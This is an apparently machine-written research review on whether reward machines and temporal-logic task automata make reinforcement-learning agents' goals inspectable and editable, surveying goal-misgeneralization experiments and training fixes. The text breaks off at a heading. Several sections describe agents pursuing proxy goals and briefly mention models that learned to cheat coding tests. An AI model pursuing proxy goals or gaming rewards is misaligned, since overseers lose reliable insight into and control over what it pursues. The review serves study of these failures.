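# Do explicit task automata make learned agents' goals more transparent and steerable?

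## The question and the concepts it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns over many attempts to increase its total reward. Usually the reward comes without an explanation, so the agent has to learn from experience what earns it.

Some researchers train the agent with more than the number. They write the task out as a finite-state machine, a diagram of stages with rules for passing from one to the next. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed one such design, the reward machine, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Their main aim was faster learning. But people can also read a diagram of stages, which raises the question of whether they can use it to read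 an agent's goals, change them, and check the agent's behaviour against them. A related question is whether such agents avoid the wrong goals that researchers have found in agents trained on the number alone.

### One task, described twice

A standard example in this literature is a delivery task in a small simulated office. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) puts the agent on a grid of squares, where it can move up, down, left or right. Some squares have coffee machines, another has an office, and several have decorations, here called plants, that break if the agent steps on them. The agent should fetch coffee, take it to the office, and avoid the plants.

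The first way to describe this task is with a scalar reward, a single number at each step. The agent gets 1 when it arrives at the office with coffee and every plant intact, and 0 at every other step. From these numbers it learns a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. At first the agent wanders, and nearly every attempt earns 0. When an attempt happens to earn a 1, the training algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. But the agent can't tell from that attempt alone whether the reward was for the coffee, the office, or the particular route. It needs further attempts to distinguish these possibilities.

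The agent's position alone does not determine its reward. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give a four-move example from a version of the task in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back right, then moves down twice into the office and receives a reward of 1. If it had skipped the coffee machine, the same final step would have earned 0. The agent therefore needs some form of memory, which a scalar reward alone does not provide.

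The second description uses propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about the environment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A detector called the labelling function determines which propositions are true at each step. A finite-state machine is in exactly one of a fixed number of states at any moment, and its inputs move it from one state to another. Here the inputs are the propositions, and the whole machine fits in a small table.

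| Current stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs coffee | Agent reaches a coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Needs coffee | Agent steps on a plant | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Has coffee | Agent reaches the office | Delivered (end) | 1 |
| Has coffee | Agent steps on a plant | Failed (end) | 0 |
| Either of these | Anything else | No change | 0 |

A machine like this is a task automaton, and because it also gives out the reward, it is a reward machine too. Its current stage is the machine state, and the condition that moves it to the next stage of the task, such as reaching a coffee machine, is a subgoal. A subpolicy is the part of the agent's behaviour that serves one stage or one subgoal. The English names of the stages are just for convenience. In the original diagram, the two working stages are *u*₀ and *u*₁, and a reader gets their meaning from the propositions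 on the arrows.

In the four-move run, the automaton starts in "needs coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine, stays there for two steps, and ends in "delivered" with a reward of 1. The two descriptions give the same reward for every run, but only the automaton lets the agent see the reasons for it. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody has to program the reward function in any case, so the order of coffee first and office second already exists in code, which ordinary training hides from the agent. The automaton also gives the agent the memory it was missing, since the policy now receives the automaton's state along with the position.

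### Eventually, always and until

Drawing automata by hand gets tedious, so many researchers write the task as a formula and have software build the automaton. They usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* traces LTL to a 1977 paper by Pnueli. Three LTL operators are enough here. "Eventually *p*" means that *p* is true now or at some later step. "Always *p*" means that *p* is true now and at every later step. "*p* until *q*" means that *q* comes true at some point and *p* holds at every step before that; the encyclopedia's example is "I will keep trying until I succeed".

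With F for "eventually" and G for "always", the delivery task becomes:

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant

The formula means that the agent is eventually at the coffee machine, is at the office at that time or later, and is never on a plant. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) builds on a theorem that software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences of events satisfying the formula. A person can therefore write the task in whichever form is easier, and the agent can train with the automaton.

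It is less clear whether formulas are easy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends logic over reward functions, arguing that logic is concise and intuitive to humans, while a numerical reward for a task like patrolling between points is hard to interpret and may miss the true objective. Formulas are concise, but they can be easy to misread. For example, adding "not office until coffee" to the formula above would forbid the agent from cutting through the office on its way to the coffee machine, which the table allows, even though the addition seems only to restate the order. Similarly, the "always" clause permanently forbids stepping on plants, whereas the table forbids it only until the coffee arrives. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, surveyed learners and researchers who work in formal methods, robotics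 and related fields. Both groups misunderstood LTL in similar ways, and most of the errors came in translating English into LTL, which is what a person has to do when writing a task for an agent.

### Inspect, edit and audit

"Transparent" and "steerable" each cover several properties, and an agent may well have one without the others. It helps to separate three abilities and decide in advance what would count as evidence for each.

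To *inspect* an agent is to read its subgoals. Evidence that this works has to come from people who did not build the system, who should be able to look at the automaton or formula and correctly say what it allows and what the agent will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification allows. They showed 62 adults, some familiar with formal methods, specifications in a relative of LTL and asked whether each one guaranteed that a team would win a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning they did guarantee a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and showing them the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

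The result shows that readability needs testing, but not that people cannot read small automata, because these formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and the table above is much simpler. Hardly anyone was testing readability at the time. Siu and colleagues also collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors.

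To *edit* an agent is to change its subgoals with a predictable effect. For example, the office also has a mail room, so one could replace "coffee" with "mail" in the table. To test whether the edit works, an experimenter would write down a prediction before the run and compare it with what the agent does, over many edits and office layouts. The rest of the behaviour would have to stay the same. The amount of retraining also matters, because if the agent has to learn the new task from the beginning, the experimenter has trained a second agent, which is possible with a scalar reward too.

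To *audit* an agent is to check whether its behaviour matches its subgoals. Part of this can be done mechanically, by feeding the log of propositions from a run through the automaton and seeing which state it ends in. But the log is accurate only if the labelling function is, and Parac and colleagues stress that real detectors, whether sensors or AI models, are rarely perfect. If the detector misses a broken plant, the run will pass. A run without violations in a familiar office also doesn't show what the agent would do in an unfamiliar one. Good evidence for an audit would therefore include an independent record of what happened, runs in situations unlike those in training, and a demonstration that the method catches agents with a known fault.

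### The written task and the learned goal

The table is readable because a person wrote it, or software derived it from a formula that a person wrote. It is complete before training starts, and an untrained agent has the same table as a fully trained one, so we can't learn from it what the trained network has learned to aim at.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective, which the designer rewarded, from the behavioural objective, which the agent's behaviour appears to serve. Training an agent on the intended objective does not guarantee that its behavioural objective will match. Goal misgeneralization is their term for cases where an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The goal an agent pursues in new situations can depend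 on factors that are not part of the reward. In the maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), it depended on which features of the training goal were most salient and on what the agent had learned to seek in an earlier stage of training.

Those agents trained on plain scalar rewards, but the same gap could arise with an automaton. Suppose the only coffee machine in every training office stands in the north-west corner. A policy that heads for that corner moves the automaton to "has coffee" as reliably as a policy that heads for coffee. Both collect the same rewards, and the table gives the subgoal as coffee for both. The two policies behave differently only when somebody moves the coffee machine.

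The automaton helps somewhat at that point. While the agent stands in the empty corner, the machine state stays at "needs coffee", so an observer can see at which stage the run is stuck. With a scalar reward, the observer would see a row of zeros, which is also how a successful run looks until its last step. The automaton thus helps an observer notice the wrong goal after the fact, which is weaker than knowing about it beforehand.

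### The case for automata and the main doubt

Supporters of task automata can point first to their named stages. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide behaviour into skills, contrasts the forces at a robot's joints, which are very hard to interpret, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". People may be able to follow and correct the agent's behaviour when it is described in steps like these. A task automaton's stages are named from the start, so nobody has to guess the names after training.

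The current stage is also known, because software outside the network computes it from the propositions and passes it to the policy. In Giuri and colleagues' design, the policy may aim to make one proposition true and then, once the automaton has moved on, aim for the next. An observer can read the stage directly instead of decoding it from the network's internal activity. If the agent always fails after picking up the coffee, the problem is probably in how it handles the second stage.

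In some designs, the parts can also be replaced. Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, train one subpolicy for each subgoal and then recombine the subpolicies for new tasks, with 10 to 50 retraining steps and no further experience in the environment. Whether a part can be replaced depends on how the network is built. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe one method with a separate network for each machine state and another with a single network for all states, so the second has no separate part to replace.

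The main doubt is about what the agent does between the automaton's stages. A neural network determines everything the agent does between "needs coffee" and "has coffee", and the automaton does not show how. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) calls the policies of deep reinforcement learning black boxes. Its remedy is to make the high-level choice among skills inspectable, but the agent still learns the skills themselves. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers some methods that are interpretable only through their reward function. By that standard, the agent that wants coffee and the agent that wants the north-west corner are equally interpretable, because they share a reward function.

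Adding stages to the automaton, such as one for leaving the room and another for reaching the corridor, would shorten each opaque stretch. But every new stage needs propositions that a detector can recognise, and it makes the diagram longer to read. Somebody also has to think of the right propositions, as a designer did with the plants in the table. Without a proposition for colleagues, an agent that shoves one aside on its way to the coffee machine takes the automaton through the same states as before and receives its full reward.

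## Goal misgeneralization in agents trained on a scalar reward

Researchers have trained real agents with the same fault as the imaginary one that walks to the north-west corner instead of the coffee machine. These agents learned from plain scalar rewards that were correct throughout training, and they are the baseline that agents trained with a task automaton would have to improve on.

### Capable, but after the wrong thing

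Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by writing the intended objective as a reward function *R* of the current state, the action and the next state, and the behavioural objective as a different reward function, *R′*. They also require that the agent earn little reward under *R* out of distribution, that is, in situations that differ systematically from those in training.

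The definition leaves open how little reward is "little", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. It is more exact about acting capably. Langosco and colleagues compare "agents", which are policies that pursue some goal, with "devices", which map each observation to an action and pursue nothing. For a recorded run τ, they calculate how probable the run would be under each kind of policy:

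p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

The agent sum covers every reward function the policy might be pursuing, and the device sum covers every device. If reward is low and the policy's runs are on average more probable under the agent sum than under the device sum, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. The same calculation ranks the candidates for *R′*, because a reward function that makes the observed run more probable is a better guess at the policy's goal.

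Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on scripted runs in a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a script that always walked to the goal's former square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that wandered at random until it reached a memorised path a probability of 0.07. A script that walked to the correct square also scored 0.9999, so the formula can detect that a policy has a goal, but the reward is needed to show that the goal is wrong. The sums become intractable in larger environments, so for their video-game experiments they argued from behaviour, naming a plausible *R′* and showing that the agent acted accordingly.

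An agent that gets stuck or flails in a new situation has lost its capability, which is a different failure from goal misgeneralization and usually less harmful. The boundary is not always clear. A game agent that can't jump high enough to reach a coin on a ledge might run past it to the end of the level. It looks goal-directed and earns nothing, which satisfies the definition above. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, exclude such cases by also requiring the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well, and they call this definition provisional.

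A faulty reward is a different problem. If the designer of the delivery task had forgotten about the plants, an agent that tramples them would collect its full reward, and the designer would have to correct the reward function. The agent that heads for the corner scores badly on a reward function that is already right. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that unwanted behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on. The difference would show up in a log of rewards, provided that somebody still computes the reward after training.

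### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first experimental demonstrations, using Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 such levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

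The training levels varied, but the coin was always in the same position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went after it far more often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. An agent they trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

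The original agent had at most a weak tendency to pursue the coin, and that tendency may depend on the details of training. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so both teams compared the agent's results with what would happen if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this comparison predicts, while Shah and colleagues' agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

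A further test on CoinRun suggests that inspecting part of such an agent can mislead people about its goal. The training algorithm produces an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates peaked when the agent was touching the wall, so an observer relying on them would have expected it to stop there. But the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor's goal was therefore to move right and the critic's was to reach the wall, and neither was to get the coin.

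The cheese maze gives a similar result. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Slightly varying the cheese's position during training helped less than slight variation did in CoinRun. When the experimenters spread the cheese over larger and larger regions around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Other researchers later used this task to look for the goal inside the network.

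In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to find it by going to a fixed location. At test time, the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward in training.

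The last experiment, keys and chests, is the closest to a task with subgoals. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was worthwhile. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless, and sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. It had learned to treat collecting keys as something like a goal in itself, rather than only as a step towards opening chests.

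According to Langosco and colleagues, these failures require two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new settings, and some proxy, such as the right-hand wall, must correlate with reward during training but not later. Even when both conditions hold, an agent may still learn the intended goal, but proxies are often easier to learn because they rely on simpler features or because the agent encounters them more often than the reward.

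### When the agent had the information

The CoinRun training levels contained no evidence that the agent had learned the wrong goal. In two cases from Shah and colleagues, the agent's goal misgeneralized even though the agent had access to the information it needed.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gets a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere, and it can observe the rewards it has received so far. During training, a partner that knows the order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent kept following despite the negative rewards and did far worse than a random policy. It could have used those rewards to switch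 to exploring on its own. The agent came from earlier research on learning by imitation and was not designed to fail.

The other case is a 14 by 14 grid with apples, shields and monsters. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and being caught by a monster gives a reward of −1. A shield gives no reward, but it destroys the next monster that attacks. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though it had been rewarded in training for eating apples and never for collecting shields. It gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include some time without monsters,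 behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

A correct reward therefore does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, even if the agent can observe the reward. Shah and colleagues note that many of their examples were designed to produce this failure and so are weak evidence of how often it happens.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. With the positions shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number and chose A anyway. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted, and further training on shuffled questions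 repaired the damage unevenly. Every rewarded answer was correct, so despite the paper's title this is not reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Reward hacking did occur in Anthropic's experiments with models that learned to cheat in coding environments, which thezvi discusses in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, first prepared a model to answer as one of two characters, each of which answers questions with one label and refuses questions with the other. Reinforcement learning on questions with one label raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy to zero on identical questions with the other label. The researchers built the fault in, so their result proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common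 it is.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The coin experiments suggest remedying the problem by including some levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), determines how many such levels ordinary training needs, and whether another training objective could work with fewer.

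A level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, and rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and does as well as possible on the rest, so its average shortfall over training is at most α. Ordinary training maximizes expected reward, and in practice it stops within a small margin ε of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, this mouse is within the margin, and training may well stop there. If a fraction β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and the mouse loses more than *C* on each of them, its average shortfall is more than β*C*, which can be large.

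The proof shows only that the failure is possible. The theorem does not model the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which affect which of the acceptable policies an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. Regret is the reward that the best policy for a level would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest, and the agent tries to make that maximum as small as possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner can no longer make up for its failures on levels where the cheese happens to be there, because the adversary will choose only levels where it isn't.

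The guarantee holds because a policy that can see the whole level and acts optimally in each one has zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels. The levels met after deployment are one such mix, so regret there is also at most ε. An adversary that minimized reward instead of maximizing regret could keep choosing mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every policy earns nothing in these mazes, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose them.

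Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In two, a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in a corner in one maze and on a dish in the other. The third is a version of keys and chests. Agents trained on a fixed random mix of levels misgeneralized in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

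The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them produced a mouse that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with less. The most robust method combined an adversary that edits levels as well as replaying them with a program that computes the exact best score for each level. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it can be used only when somebody can write a solver for the task. The practical substitute treats the agent's highest score so far on a level as the best possible. In keys and chests, an agent rarely stumbles on a high score when chests are few, so the estimated regret was too low. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse there than ordinary training.

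The approach also assumes that someone can generate distinguishing levels, even without knowing which ones they are, and that the reward is correct in those levels. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could not replay any, and only a version that could create new ones by editing levels avoided the failure. In the office example, nobody has to identify the proxy in advance, but some training layout must have a coffee machine outside the north-west corner.

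### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

None of this shows which goal a given agent has learned. Brown and Young tried to predict the goal from the agent's training history alone.

Brown and Young's agents move around mazes of 8 by 8 squares, where each square is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent sees the maze as an image, earns 1 for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. There are twelve goal objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on one of eight objects. This added 96 agents, and the main analysis covers all 108. For the predictive model, they added 190 agents trained with a distractor object, which had no effect on the reward, in some or all of their mazes, for a total of 298.

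Each test maze contained two objects, and the experimenters recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Most pairs did not include an object the agent had trained on, so there was often no right answer. The study is therefore about how goals generalize, not only about failures.

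An agent trained only to find red crosses made mostly consistent choices between other objects, such as a blue ring and a green plus. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system that ranks chess players, so that a higher score means a higher chance of being chosen. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Averaged over all the agents and excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. A single ranking of objects thus describes most of what an agent does in these tests, even though the agent was never trained to rank objects.

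Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. They were most attracted to crosses and least attracted to black, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. The agent trained on red crosses preferred other crosses to other red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds. This exception helps reconcile the results with those of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent went by colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The two studies used different networks and drawings, and the tendency to favour shape over colour seems to depend on the particular shape and colour.

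Earlier goals also affected agents' preferences in ways that the second-stage reward alone does not reveal. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier goal interfered with learning the later one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became keener on red and developed a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

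The predictive model, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list *w* of ten numbers. An object is a list φ that marks its colour and its shape. Its value to the agent is

*v* = φ · *Sw*

where *S* is a table of numbers describing how strongly each feature registers and how far features get confused with one another. The chance that the agent goes for an object when it is alone in the maze is e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*), so a higher value means a more determined agent.

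To predict an agent's preferences, the model runs through a simplified version of its training. For each stage it adjusts *w* step by step to raise the chance of reaching that stage's goal, plus a small bonus, weighted by a constant τ, for staying undecided. The bonus keeps values from growing without limit, and if the process runs to the end, the goal's value settles at 1/τ. Without distractors, the result of a stage has a simple form:

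new *w* = old *w* + (1/τ − *v*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖² · *S*ᵀφ

Here *v* is the goal's value before the stage began, and 1/τ − *v* is how much it still has to rise. The update adds that amount in the direction of the goal's features, with more salient features getting a larger share. What the agent had learned about other features mostly stays the same, which explains why it still prefers blue diamonds.

The same formula explains the weak interest in crosses. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so values settle at about 1.43. If training starts from zero, their fitted table implies that an agent trained on red diamonds already gives a red cross a value of about 0.60, largely because it is red. In the second stage, that value has to rise only 58% as far as it would from zero, so the cross shape gains correspondingly less.

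The table *S*, the constant τ and a starting value contain 57 adjustable numbers in total, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young measured the model's error by how far its predicted choices diverged from the real ones. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up the values of features. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of those with two. The error rose to 0.185, still well below the 0.264 of a version that used only the last stage. The order of the stages mattered less than the individual cases suggest, since a version that left out order did almost as well on the full data, with an error of 0.153.

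Brown and Young trained small agents in a toy world, using one kind of network and one training algorithm. They trained each agent only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the individual cases. The preference for shape probably comes from the type of image-processing network, which is known to favour shape. The experimenters also made the model's task easier by building the objects from a short list of colours and shapes and giving the model that list. In CoinRun, somebody would first have to think of "the right-hand end" as a feature the agent might come to value.

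## How a reward machine states a task and trains an agent

The training algorithm in CoinRun received only a single number, whereas a reward machine also gives the algorithm the structure of the task. How the algorithm uses this structure affects how fast the agent learns and which parts of the trained agent a person can read.

### The formal definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine, which is all that the delivery task needs, as a list of five items:

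⟨*U*, *u*₀, *F*, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

*U* is a finite set of working states, and every run starts in the state *u*₀. *F* is a set of terminal states, which end the run. The transition function δᵤ and the reward function δᵣ both take the current machine state *u* and the set σ of propositions that are true at that step. δᵤ returns the next machine state, and δᵣ returns a number. When the agent takes action *a* in environment state *s* and arrives in state *s′*, the labelling function *L* gives σ = *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

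For the delivery task, the propositions are "coffee", "office" and "plant". *U* contains *u*₀ (needs coffee) and *u*₁ (has coffee), and *F* contains "delivered" and "failed". The functions are:

- δᵤ(*u*₀, σ) = failed if σ contains plant; *u*₁ if σ contains coffee but not plant; otherwise *u*₀
- δᵤ(*u*₁, σ) = failed if σ contains plant; delivered if σ contains office but not plant; otherwise *u*₁
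- δᵣ(*u*₁, σ) = 1 if σ contains office but not plant
- δᵣ = 0 in all other cases

Three propositions can form eight sets, and the functions cover all eight, including sets that never occur in this environment. If "coffee" and "office" came true at the same step, the machine would move to *u*₁ without a reward, and the agent would have to be at the office again later. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) would count that single step as a delivery. The reward machine and the formula agree in the simulated environment, where no coffee machine is inside the office, but they would specify different tasks in a building that had one there.

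The published machine has changed in a similar detail. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, the delivery arrow fires whenever the agent reaches the office with coffee, even if it breaks a plant in the same step. The later version also requires that no plant breaks. The stages have the same names in both versions, so a person inspecting a machine has to read the exact conditions on its arrows.

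Designers also choose the reward for a failure, and anyone who can read the machine can see that choice. Breaking a plant earns 0 in the machine above, so the agent loses only its chance of earning the reward of 1. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Alechina and Logan give the same event a reward of minus infinity.

In the full definition, each machine state can output a reward function instead of a number. This function computes the reward from *s*, *a* and *s′*. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to penalise a simulated robot for applying large forces to its joints. The penalty depends on the exact forces, which no proposition represents, so a reader needs the formula as well as the diagram.

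### Why the policy needs the machine state

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume Markovian rewards. If the state includes only the agent's position, the delivery reward is not Markovian, because it also depends on whether the agent has already collected coffee.

In the four-move run, for example, the agent stands on its starting square twice, before and after collecting the coffee. The best move is left the first time and down the second. A policy that receives only the position has to treat both visits alike.

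The remedy is to give the policy the pair (*s*, *u*). The starting square then appears as two different situations, one with *u*₀ and one with *u*₁, and the policy can learn a different move for each. The reward is now Markovian, because *u* records the only fact about the past that matters to it. For the pairs, the probability of each outcome is:

*p′*((*s′*, *u′*) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise

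Adding the reward machine's state to the environment's state does not change how the environment behaves, because the machine only updates in response to it. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected reward in this enlarged problem as in the original, so standard algorithms work without modification and keep their guarantees.

A small machine adds only modestly to the number of states the agent must learn over. The version of the office in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) has 165 positions, so two working machine states would make 330 pairs of position and machine state. The machine state leaves out everything else about the past, such as which coffee machine the agent used or how long it took. It is also only as accurate as the labels. Parac and colleagues point out that when labels are noisy, the agent can hold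 only a belief about which state the machine is in.

### Replaying each step for every stage

Toro Icarte and colleagues build their training methods on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action. The estimate *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*) stands for the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in the situation (*s*, *u*) and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. After each step, the algorithm computes a target,

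*r* + γ · max *q*(*s′*, *u′*, *a′*)

where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. The learning rate α sets how far. If the run has ended, the target is just *r*.

Plain Q-learning on the pairs (*s*, *u*) uses the machine only as a memory. It updates one estimate per step, the one for the machine state that the agent was really in. But the algorithm has the whole machine, so it can also work out what the same movement would have earned at every other stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these additional records counterfactual experiences. For each machine state *ū* in *U*, the algorithm stores the record

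(*s*, *ū*, *a*, δᵣ(*ū*, σ), *s′*, δᵤ(*ū*, σ))

and learns from all of them.

Suppose that the agent has no coffee, stands on the square just above the office and moves down into it. Let all estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The labelling function reports "office", and one real step produces two updates:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | New estimate for "down" |
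|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs coffee (real) | 0 | Needs coffee | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Has coffee (replayed) | 1 | Delivered | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

Plain Q-learning would have made only the first update and learned nothing useful. With the replay, the agent already has a reason to move down from this square once it has coffee. If it later steps onto this square from the one above, still without coffee, the replay gives a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for making that move with coffee, and the estimate rises to 0.225. The agent can thus learn the route backwards from the office before it has ever picked up a coffee.

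The replay is valid because the machine state does not affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions. An agent that moves down from that square reaches the office with or without coffee. If carrying a cup made a robot slower, the environment state *s* would have to include the cup, or the replayed records would be false. The method provably converges to an optimal policy if this independence holds, the estimates are stored in a table, and the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, which is a standard requirement. The guarantee does not hold when a neural network produces the estimates.

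The replay changes the task stage in each record but not the surroundings. If the only coffee machine in every training office stands in the north-west corner, it stands there in every replayed record too, so the extra data cannot help the agent distinguish coffee from the corner.

The 2018 version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. For three office tasks whose machines have four, four and five states, it learns 13 sets in parallel. If the estimates are stored in tables, its updates are identical to those of counterfactual experience. If neural networks compute the estimates, it trains one network per machine state, whereas counterfactual experience trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

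Separate networks are less modular than they look. The training target for collecting coffee includes the highest value estimate at the next stage, so the values learned for "needs coffee" reflect how far each coffee machine is from the office. The agent can therefore choose the coffee machine that makes the whole trip shortest, and the "needs coffee" subpolicy serves the rest of the task too, even though its arrow is labelled only with coffee.

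### One option for each arrow

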